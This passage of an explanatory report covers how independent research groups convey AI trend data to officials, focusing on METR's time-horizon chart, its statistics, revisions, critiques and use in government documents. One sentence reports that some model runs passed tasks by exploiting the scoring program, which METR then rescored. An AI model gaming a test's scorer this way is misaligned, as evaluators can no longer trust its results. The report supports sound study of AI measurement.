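# How independent research organizations translate AI trend data for policymakers

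## Who turns AI data into briefings for officials

Governments are writing rules, budgets and export controls that depend on how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is improving. A few test AI systems themselves, but most take their figures from outside research organizations. These organizations measure how much computing power goes into AI systems and what the systems can do, fit trends to the results, and summarize the trends so that an official can read them in a few minutes. Epoch AI, METR, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are among the most prominent. All four call themselves independent, but they differ a good deal in size, funding and how much advice they are willing to give.

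### The four organizations

Epoch AI, based in San Francisco, began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine-learning models. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, the success of their 2022 paper on computing trends led them to found the organization. Epoch had 13 people in its first year. In 2025 it had 21 full-time staff, raised $10.3 million and spent $5 million (Epoch AI 2026). It publishes databases of AI models, chips and data centers, tests new models, and combines many test results into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most of its money comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which gave about $48 million, or some 95%, of the gifts since 2022 for which Epoch AI's *Funders* lists an amount. Epoch also sells research to governments and AI companies, including OpenAI, which paid for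 its mathematics test FrontierMath, and it holds some of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks. Its rule on advocacy is the strictest of the four organizations. The rule bars lobbying and policy recommendations but lets Epoch analyze the consequences of a policy. For example, Epoch says it could estimate how many developers a regulation would cover if it applied above a certain amount of computing power, and add that keeping the number small will require a higher threshold. That comes close to advice for an official who already wants a narrow rule.

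METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") studies AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. It started as a team called ARC Evals and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. METR names 27 technical and six operations staff, besides its leadership and policy staff, and GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* puts its annual revenue at $14 million. Its best-known product is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In 2026 it added a Frontier Risk Report. For that report it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026). METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses a large amount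 of free access to their models. Foundations, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute support it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, but its description of itself includes no rule on advocacy like Epoch's. Its stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and it has proposed a way to better inform the public about the risk of losing control of AI. These aims bear on what METR chooses to measure, though they don't make its measurements wrong.

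RAND is far older and larger. The U.S. Army Air Forces backed it as a research project in 1946, and it became an independent nonprofit in 1948. It has about 1,850 employees, according to doc.surf's *RAND Corporation*, and most work on subjects other than AI. RAND's *How We're Funded* lists revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 fiscal year, about 71% of it from U.S. federal agencies. Its AI work sits mainly in the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology, which estimates how much computing power and electricity advanced AI needs. Donors, not government clients, fund much of the center's research. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave $6 million that went to a predecessor of the center. RAND says it does not advocate for specific policies or political outcomes, but this rule seems to exclude campaigning and allow advice. RAND promises leaders "sharp recommendations", the center drafts specific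 legal and policy options, and RAND had a part in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

CSET, a research center within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, was founded in early 2019. Open Philanthropy was its main funder from the start, and an enlarged grant later brought CSET's total funding above $100 million over five years. CSET (2026) thanks a different set of donors for gifts in 2025, with the individual donor Craig Falls and Google's charitable arm at the top. The small donors include the chipmaker Nvidia, which matters because CSET also studies chip exports. CSET produces reports, translations and public data tools such as the Supply Chain Explorer, which shows where China has gained ground in making semiconductors. One 2025 report drew on nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military. CSET's *Funding Policy* rules out advocacy and lobbying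 but lets researchers assess which actions would serve security interests. CSET has no house view and its researchers may disagree in public, so a finding reflects the views of its authors more than those of the center.

The four organizations are not fully independent of one another. Coefficient Giving has funded three of them. METR paid Epoch to build a test of software engineering, RAND and METR run a joint project on biological risk, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was on Epoch's board in January 2026. Officials should therefore give agreement between two of these organizations somewhat less weight than agreement between two fully independent ones.

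### What the figures mean

Five terms recur in almost everything these organizations send to governments.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers often keep such details private, so outsiders have to estimate them. If the chips were idle half the time, the true total would be half as large.

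A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. For instance, the hardest tier of Epoch's FrontierMath had 48 private questions in January 2026, and models had collectively solved 17 of them, or 35%. Because this figure pools every model's successes, any single model did not necessarily score that high. By September, Epoch had declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models scored too high for it to distinguish between them.

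A confidence interval expresses the statistical uncertainty of an estimate as a range. If a model answers 24 of 48 questions correctly, its score is 50%, but with so few questions the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 64%. Another model that answers 28 correctly, or 58%, may be no better. The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled, not for whether they resemble anything that people need done.

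Doubling time is the period in which a growing quantity doubles. Over t months, a quantity with a doubling time of T months grows by a factor of 2^(t/T). Three such figures are in circulation:

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of notable AI models | 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| Length of task that AI agents can complete | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 9 months | 2.5-fold |

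Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025) gives the five-month figure, METR's *Why donate?* gives the seven-month figure, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives the nine-month figure, which dates from October 2026. They measure different things, so none of them is the speed of AI as a whole, and an official who applies the rate for one quantity to another will be badly wrong. Over three years, a quantity that doubles every five months grows about 147-fold, compared with 35-fold for one that doubles every seven months.

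On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples. The step from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP is as long as the step from 10^25 to 10^26, although the second covers ten times as many operations. Steady exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line, which makes a trend easy to see and extend. The scale also makes errors look smaller. An estimate that is twice the correct value appears less than a third of a tenfold step too high.

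### From measurement to official document

The five-month figure for training compute is a good example of how trend data reaches policymakers. It starts in Epoch's database, where staff record or estimate the training compute of models they class as notable. The trend is a growth rate fitted to those estimates. Stanford's AI Index, a yearly compilation of AI statistics, then redraws the data in its own design. Its editors condense the full volume into the *Policy Highlights*, a summary for policymakers in which three of the twelve charts are credited "Source: Epoch AI". By that stage the trend is a single sentence that can be used in a memo, a speech or a footnote in an official document.

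The AI Index thus passes data from a specialist source, under the name of a well-known university, to readers who may never open the original. It has also paid Epoch for analyses. Other organizations also pass on data, on a smaller scale. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a policy group, told Epoch AI that a report on Germany's AI computing strategy had relied heavily on Epoch's database of computing clusters and had informed conversations with senior German policymakers. This work brings data to people who would not otherwise see them, and the AI Index is scrupulous about credit, but caveats can be lost each time the data are passed on.

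A database of compute estimates mixes disclosed figures with inferred ones, and someone has to decide at the measurement stage which models count as notable. The *Policy Highlights* uses the word "notable" without defining it.

The fitted trend also depends on other choices, especially the period it covers. Epoch's nine-month figure for new chips describes growth since 2024, after a surge in 2023. A line fitted correctly to the same data but starting in 2023 would be steeper. In March 2026, METR published a note on how much its time-horizon estimates change with the statistical model's assumptions. Few people reading a chart will look for such a note, and the chart's trend line doesn't show the alternatives.

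The uncertainty range tends to be lost along with the chart and its caption. Stanford HAI gives "approximately every five months" and no interval, so "approximately" is the only sign that the estimate is uncertain. A briefing shortens the wording further. Epoch's headline in October 2026 was that new global AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. "New" refers to the chips sold in each quarter. If a briefing drops that word, the sentence becomes a claim about all the AI computing power in the world, which may not grow at the same pace.

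The date of an estimate is the detail most easily lost in an official document, which stays the same even if the measuring organization revises its estimate. METR's own appeal to donors still gives the seven-month doubling of task length as its headline result, although METR's later estimates show faster growth. If METR does not keep all its own pages current, a government department that gets the figure through an intermediary is unlikely to keep its documents current.

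### How the figures reach governments

Publication is the most open channel. Epoch released 38 "data insights" in 2025, including the finding on new chip capacity. Each is a short text built around one graph and one takeaway, and Epoch intends them as citable sources for busy readers. Anyone can, at least in principle, check an insight against its underlying data, and an official can cite it without speaking to Epoch.

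Governments also ask for evidence. When the Trump administration issued a request for information on high-skilled immigration, CSET's workforce team sent a formal response. METR has also sent a comment to the White House. Such consultations let an organization give its figures directly to the people drafting a policy, though the government chooses the questions.

Some researchers brief legislators on the record by testifying at hearings. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026), CSET's interim executive director and a former OpenAI board member, addressed a hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation. According to CSET (2026), Toner explained distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, and recommended ways to protect the U.S. lead. Because the same witness presents both data and advice, the senators have to separate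 the two.

In 2025 Epoch briefed members of Congress at an Aspen Institute conference, and it also briefed congressional staff and the UK government's AI directorate. RAND has a standing office for briefings, and anyone in Congress or a federal agency can request a meeting with a researcher through RAND's *Congressional Resources*. Unlike a written product, a briefing lets officials ask what the error bars are. It is hard to know whether they do, because such meetings seldom leave a public transcript.

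Researchers sometimes help write the official report itself. An Epoch researcher was in the writing group of the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review for governments of the evidence on advanced AI. This removes several intermediaries between the data and the report, because someone who knows how the data was produced is present when the wording is finalized. It also means that a supplier of evidence helps judge the evidence.

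Finally, governments buy advice. The European AI Office pays both METR and Epoch AI for technical help, and the UK's science department has hired Epoch repeatedly. *What is Epoch?* (2025), by Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, describes a project on compute trends that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned. Sevilla writes that the agency received a brief private report on its strategic questions, and that Epoch released the underlying data to the public. In such a case, outsiders can check the data but not how Epoch interpreted it for the agency.

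## How METR produces its time-horizon chart

METR's chart plots AI models by release date on the horizontal axis and time horizon on the vertical axis. A point at two hours means the model would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model may need only minutes, so the chart does not show how long an AI can work unattended. METR estimates each model's time horizon from about a thousand or more passes and failures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method.

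### Tasks, human times and model runs

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) supplied seven research problems in machine learning, and METR counts each as taking eight hours. Models from before 2023 could do few of these tasks, so METR wrote 66 much shorter ones, the Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), which take people one to 30 seconds.

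A three-second task is to pick out which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out the rules for converting data from one format to another from examples, and write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A program scores every attempt, which keeps the results objective but limits the suite to work whose outcome a program can check.

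METR pays professionals to do each task and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours, not two and a half.

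For the first paper, METR collected more than 800 timed human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 succeeded. METR's researchers estimated the human time for 21 tasks because they had no usable measurements for them.

These professionals start each task without knowing the project, which greatly affects how long they take. Kwa and colleagues had both outside contractors and the code's maintainers make some of the same repairs to METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, though someone who knows the project might finish it in 20 minutes.

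METR then connects each AI model to a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run commands and see the results, and runs it on every task several times. The first paper used about eight runs per task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posted new estimates as models came out, gives six. If a task has a graded score, METR converts it to a pass or a failure by comparing it with what people achieved. Staff also look for runs in which the model passed by exploiting the scoring program, and rescore them. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model, and METR does not evaluate every model. In mid-2026 the missing models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the highest model on the chart may not be the most capable one on the market.

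### The success curve

Models succeed less often at tasks that take people longer. In the original data, the logarithm of human time accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate. METR describes this relationship with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones. For each model the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

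where p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task in human time, and h and β are two numbers that METR fits to the model's results. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. So h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how fast success falls off around that point. Another way to write the curve is that the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β, which means that every doubling of task length cuts the odds by the same proportion.

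METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It also gives less weight to similar tasks, so a family of four counts twice as much as a single task instead of four times as much.

Once the curve is in place, METR can read off a horizon at any success threshold q:

horizon at q = h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β)

At a success threshold q of 80%, (1 − q)/q is one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). This is always shorter than the 50% horizon, h, and much shorter if the slope, β, is shallow.

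The 50% in the definition is an average over tasks, and few individual tasks have a success rate near 50%. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a failed two-hour task therefore won't necessarily lead to success.

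### A worked example with Claude Opus 4.5

In December 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's published 80% horizon for the model was 27 minutes. The 50% estimate became well known, and AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a co-author of the original paper, opens with a question about what it means.

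The two published horizons, 289 and 27 minutes, are enough to calculate the slope. Their ratio is 10.7, so the formula becomes 4^(1/β) = 10.7, which gives β = ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.585. With this slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. The curve gives Opus 4.5 a 71% chance of success at a one-hour task and a 43% chance at an eight-hour task. Because the decline is slow, the model fails at many tasks shorter than five hours and succeeds at a good number of longer ones, so "can do tasks of up to five hours" would be a poor description.

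GPT-5, which METR had tested four months earlier, has a steeper curve. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for it as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which gives a slope of about 0.815. The formula then fills in the other thresholds for both models:

| Success threshold | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (published) | 2 h 17 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 60% | 1 h 23 min | 2 h 24 min |
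| 70% | 48 min | 1 h 8 min |
| 80% (published) | 25 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 9 min | 7 min |

At the 50% threshold, Opus 4.5's time horizon is more than twice as long as GPT-5's. At 80% the two are nearly equal, and above about 82% GPT-5's is longer. The same test results can thus support a headline about a doubling in four months or one about no progress, depending on the threshold. Both thresholds are valid, but a horizon means very little unless its threshold is reported with it. The 90% row is less reliable than the others. Kwa and colleagues say that their data are too limited to measure horizons at very high success rates such as 95%, and METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating it would require many more very short tasks and would be more sensitive to any broken ones.

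The confidence interval comes from a bootstrap. METR randomly resamples its data, first by task family, then by task, then by run. It refits the curve each time and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For Opus 4.5, the top of the interval is 11 times the bottom, a gap of about three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at the rate in the original paper. The upper end is so high because the suite contained few tasks long enough to show where the model stops succeeding.

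METR may still be able to tell the two models apart even though GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes lies inside this interval, because both models did much the same tasks. If those tasks were unusually easy for AI, both horizons would be too high. Kwa and colleagues make this point about the whole chart, and are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any particular model's horizon.

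### The trend line and its revisions

To find the trend, METR takes the models that were at the frontier when they were released and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates. The line's slope gives the doubling time. In the March 2025 paper, the line ran from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at just under an hour. A later version added OpenAI's o3, at about 110 minutes. The doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a confidence interval from 166 to 240 days. At the 80% threshold, the horizons were four to six times shorter, but the doubling time was almost the same, at 204 days.

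METR estimates each model's horizon without using its release date, so the method does not assume exponential growth. A straight line on the logarithmic scale fitted the estimates much better than the linear and hyperbolic alternatives that METR tried. The paper already contained signs of a faster recent pace, with o3 above the long-run line and a doubling time of 143 days for the 2024 models alone.

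In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which kept the method but enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, adding longer tasks and removing some flawed ones. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time was a little over four months, about 20% shorter than with the old tasks. Within months this suite had also become too easy for the newest models. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it put a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

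METR published the next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), on November 20, 2026. It reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Some news outlets described 27 hours as a full working week, although it is closer to three and a half eight-hour days.

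The share of tasks without a measured human time has grown with each revision. In the original paper, METR relied on estimates for 21 of 169 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR did so for 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates.

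| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Human times that are estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold | 12% |
| January 2026 | a little over 4 months | about 7-fold | 29% |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold | most |

The three doubling times in the table measure different things. The seven-month figure covers models since 2019, the four-month figure covers only those since 2023, and the tasks also changed. The figures are easy to confuse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a four-month doubling time to the "original plot", as does Faisal, but the original paper's headline figure was seven months.

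The choice greatly affects forecasts. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and estimated that the horizon would reach one month of work, 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 27 hours, the horizon would reach 167 after 2.6 more doublings, which at 3.6 months each would be about September 2027. This assumes that the pace holds and that the November horizons are correct.

### Tasks that need judgment

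All the results so far come from tasks that a program can score. Developers train models heavily on such tasks because reinforcement learning needs an automatic score, so one would expect models to do best on them. The original paper has some evidence on this. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 features of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but performance improved at a similar rate on both.

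The November update also includes tasks in which success depends on judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, the staff found none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

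The models are getting better at this work too. A year earlier METR had rated their evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". None of the designs was good enough for METR to use. There are too few judgment tasks to fit a trend, and METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that hard-to-verify tasks are inherently much harder to quantify. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, a longtime skeptic of claims about rapid AI progress, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the result. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore applies to checkable work, and nobody yet has a comparable rate for the rest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from company data that horizons on real work are far shorter.

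### Disputes about the tasks

Critics pointed out in late 2025 that METR's original task suite had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models advanced that year. Many of these were cybersecurity or machine learning exercises. A company could therefore raise its model's time horizon by training it on similar exercises, without making it better at software work in general.

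Running each task many times does not help much. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the runs were independent, a model would get the same result in every run on about 60% of tasks. The actual share is 83%. Once a model has passed a task twice, a third pass adds little information, so METR can only learn more by adding tasks.

METR largely accepts this criticism. The larger task suite of January 2026 partly addressed it. In a March 2026 note, METR's Alexander Barry calls the selection of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. He adds that the published confidence intervals already include this uncertainty, though only for the kinds of work in the suite.

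A related worry is contamination, where a model has seen test tasks or their solutions during training. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* raises it for the HCAST tasks. About 15% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are public, and Barry recalculated every horizon without them. Most moved by 5 to 10%, some of them upwards, which suggests that contamination is not widespread. But the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from the five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the model is just very good at this type of problem. That seems plausible, but the estimate would still depend heavily on five of the 228 tasks, which raised it by nearly five hours.

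### Disputes about the human times

Critics also object to how METR recruited its human testers. METR found them largely through its staff's professional networks rather than by randomly sampling programmers, and only a few people attempted each task. METR itself says its task times probably overstate how long the work takes people who know it. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a guide for non-specialists, reports that one of the original paper's authors has answered the critics and maintains that the central findings hold.

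Errors in the human completion times can change the trend only if they differ between short and long tasks. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, every horizon on the chart would be twice as long as it should be. The line would be higher but just as steep, so the doubling time would not change.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this in November 2026 by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. If the testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. METR also ignores failed attempts when it averages, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since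 the people who would have needed longest tend to drop out. Allowing for the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. No one has yet tested whether METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger testers, which would make the long tasks look too short compared with the easy ones and could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

Barry found an error that works in the opposite direction. Individual human times are noisy, with 80% of attempts falling within a factor of about three of the task's true length and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are therefore likely to be those whose lengths METR has overestimated. This inflates the 50% horizons of the most capable models, because those horizons depend most on the longest tasks. Barry's rough correction lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, though Barry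 could not rule out a correction of zero or 60%. A simpler check, which counts no task as longer than eight hours, lowers recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

The two corrections partly cancel out, but nobody has yet applied both to the same data. The November figures rely more on estimated times than the original paper did, so the problem is more pressing for them.

### Disputes about the curve

Until March 3, 2026, a mistake in METR's curve-fitting software made every curve a little too shallow. The software included a regularization term, a penalty that statisticians use to keep estimates from becoming extreme, and this one penalized steep slopes. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, and a flatter curve through the model's results on those tasks falls to 50% at a longer task length, which made the horizon too long. The mistake had the opposite effect on weak models,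 and it generally made 80% horizons too short.

When METR removed the penalty, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to just under 12. METR corrected the chart almost two weeks after publishing the original figure, dated the correction on the page, and explained it in Barry's note.

The correction did not fix another weakness of the logistic curve, which assumes that a capable model almost never fails a very easy task. In reality, models sometimes do. A few such failures make the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon. Barry showed this by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

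Barry then tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The results mostly stayed within METR's confidence intervals, but this is only mildly reassuring because the intervals are so wide. A logistic curve with the same slope for all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. This casts some doubt on the comparison between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 above, because part of the difference between their slopes may be noise. With a common slope, if one model's 50% horizon is longer than another's, its 80% horizon is longer by the same ratio.

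Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned the logistic curve's more basic assumption that every doubling of human time is the same increase in difficulty for an AI. They reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve instead, and estimated the difficulty of each task partly from which models had solved it. On tasks held back from the fit, their estimates were more accurate than those from a common-slope version of METR's method by all 12 measures they used.

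They found that tasks that take people longer are on average harder for AI over most of the range, but that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

This mainly changes the estimates for older models. The most affected models date from the era of GPT-4 and had horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fall outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give nearly the same results. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart thus seems to be a good record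 of how models compare in ability on these tasks, even where the conversion into minutes is doubtful.

Difficulty may also rise unevenly for longer tasks. It is not obvious why it levels off between 2 and 30 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume it will keep rising steadily beyond the current range. Horizons could rise sharply with only a modest gain in ability if difficulty levels off again somewhere above 30 hours, or stall while models continue to improve if it rises more steeply.

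### Which conclusions survive

The finding that horizons have grown exponentially holds despite all of these criticisms. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge it, ErnestScribbler's variations barely change the doubling time, and the trend looks much the same at 50% and 80% success rates. Kwa and colleagues also found exponential growth outside METR's own suite when they applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs with separate time estimates. The doubling time there was only about 70 days.

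The acceleration is probably real but less certain. Time horizons rose from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is nearly four doublings in 19 months, or about one every five months. Had the seven-month trend continued from o3, the best models would now be at about 12 hours. Measurement error could explain the speedup only if the latest horizons were overstated by a factor of more than two. Errors of that size are possible because most of the human times in the task suite are estimates. But the faster pace was already visible among the models of 2024, before METR changed the tasks.

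The horizon of an individual model is much weaker evidence. METR and its staff have produced four 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 from one set of test runs: 14 and a half hours, 12 hours, 7 hours 38 minutes after correcting for noise, and 5 hours 20 minutes after the same correction on private tasks only. These estimates vary too much to support a rule that depends on whether a model's horizon is eight hours or twelve, or to establish a modest lead of one company's model over another's.

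Errors in the level matter less to someone who wants to know when models will reach a given horizon, because horizons are growing quickly. If every horizon on the chart were ten times too long, the true values would lag the published ones by only 3.3 doublings, or about two years at the original pace and one year at the pace of November 2026.

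## The time-horizon chart in government documents

METR's chart has a large audience outside AI research. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who read it as proof that machines will soon match most human skills, safety campaigners who read it as a sign of catastrophe, and chief executives who have changed strategy because of what AI might eventually replace. According to the same article, MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Since March 2025, the chart or METR's method has also appeared in at least six documents written by or for governments.

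METR supplied the earliest figures itself, in METR's *Response to Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a comment on the Trump administration's planned AI Action Plan. The International AI Safety Report 2026 then put the trend before many governments at once. White House economists redrew the chart in April 2026 for the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of a longer economic report, and Federal Reserve staff redrew it in July for the Federal Reserve's *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, applied METR's method to its own cybersecurity tasks. It published the results in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* and, in May 2026, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

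| Document | Success threshold | Period | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's comment | Not stated | Previous five years | No range |
| International AI Safety Report | 80%, with 50% in one passage | 2019 to 2025 | No range with the figure, several caveats in words |
| White House chapter | 50%, in the chart's title only | 2019 to 2025 | No range |
| Federal Reserve note | 50% | February 2019 to March 2026 | A statement that the chart omits the intervals |
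| AISI's trends report | 50% | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | Doubling time labelled an upper bound |
| AISI's May 2026 update | 80% | From late 2024 | A range for each model, many caveats in words |

### METR's comment on the AI Action Plan

METR sent its comment on March 15, 2025, shortly before it published the paper that introduced the chart. METR told the government that the time horizon had grown more than 100-fold in five years, from a few seconds to over 30 minutes, and that if the trend continued, AI systems would handle month-long tasks within five more years. This projection is consistent with a doubling time of seven months. A working month of 167 hours is 334 times as long as 30 minutes, so reaching it would take 8.4 doublings, or 4.9 years.

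The figures are sound, but METR left out most of what a reader needs to interpret them. In the comment, METR refers to tasks done "at a given level of reliability" but never names the level. It must have been 50%, because METR's 80% horizons at the time were about 15 minutes at most. METR doesn't mention that the tasks were mostly software, and it gives no range, although the paper put the arrival of month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031. It also predicts work "at or above the level of human experts", a strong phrase for models that would fail half the time. METR omitted these caveats itself, whereas caveats usually disappear as figures pass from one organization to the next.

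The omissions did little harm to METR's requests. For example, METR asked that the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead the writing of formal standards for how developers measure critical capabilities, including long-horizon autonomy. That request makes sense at any threshold, whereas a deadline based on the phrase "within 5 years" would not.

### The International AI Safety Report

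The report uses METR's 80% chart. It states that AI systems succeed about 80% of the time at well-specified software tasks that take an expert 30 minutes, and that this task length has doubled every seven months. When the report came out in February 2026, METR's best-known figure was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. An official who saw both figures would have found them almost tenfold apart, though they appeared to come from the same chart.

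The document does not name the model behind the 30-minute figure, but its passage on the limits of current systems shows that it was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The passage says the best systems reach 50% success on tasks of just over two hours and 80% only on tasks of 25 minutes, and METR published those figures for GPT-5. Most of the gap therefore comes from the threshold, which accounts for a factor of 5.5 in GPT-5's case, while the newer model accounts for a factor of only 2.1. The 30-minute figure would not have needed to change if it had been based on Opus 4.5, whose 80% horizon was 27 minutes.

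The 80% success rate was the better choice for officials, who mostly want to know what they can rely on. The writers still warn that it is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions. They add that METR's tasks lack features of real software work, such as incomplete information and coordination with others, and that few projections exist for other fields. They are less careful elsewhere. In a passage on AI agents, they write that the "complexity" of software tasks doubles every seven months, though METR measures only how long the tasks take people. In one place they project that AI will be able to do hours-long tasks "by 2027", and in another they give 2027–2028.

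Summaries can also easily omit the success threshold. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* includes the seven-month doubling, the restriction to certain software tasks and the projection of tasks lasting several hours by 2027, but its sentences on the trend leave out the 80% success rate. Without it, the projection looks out of date, because METR had already estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5 in December 2025. At 80% success, tasks of several hours were still well out of reach.

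### The White House and Federal Reserve charts

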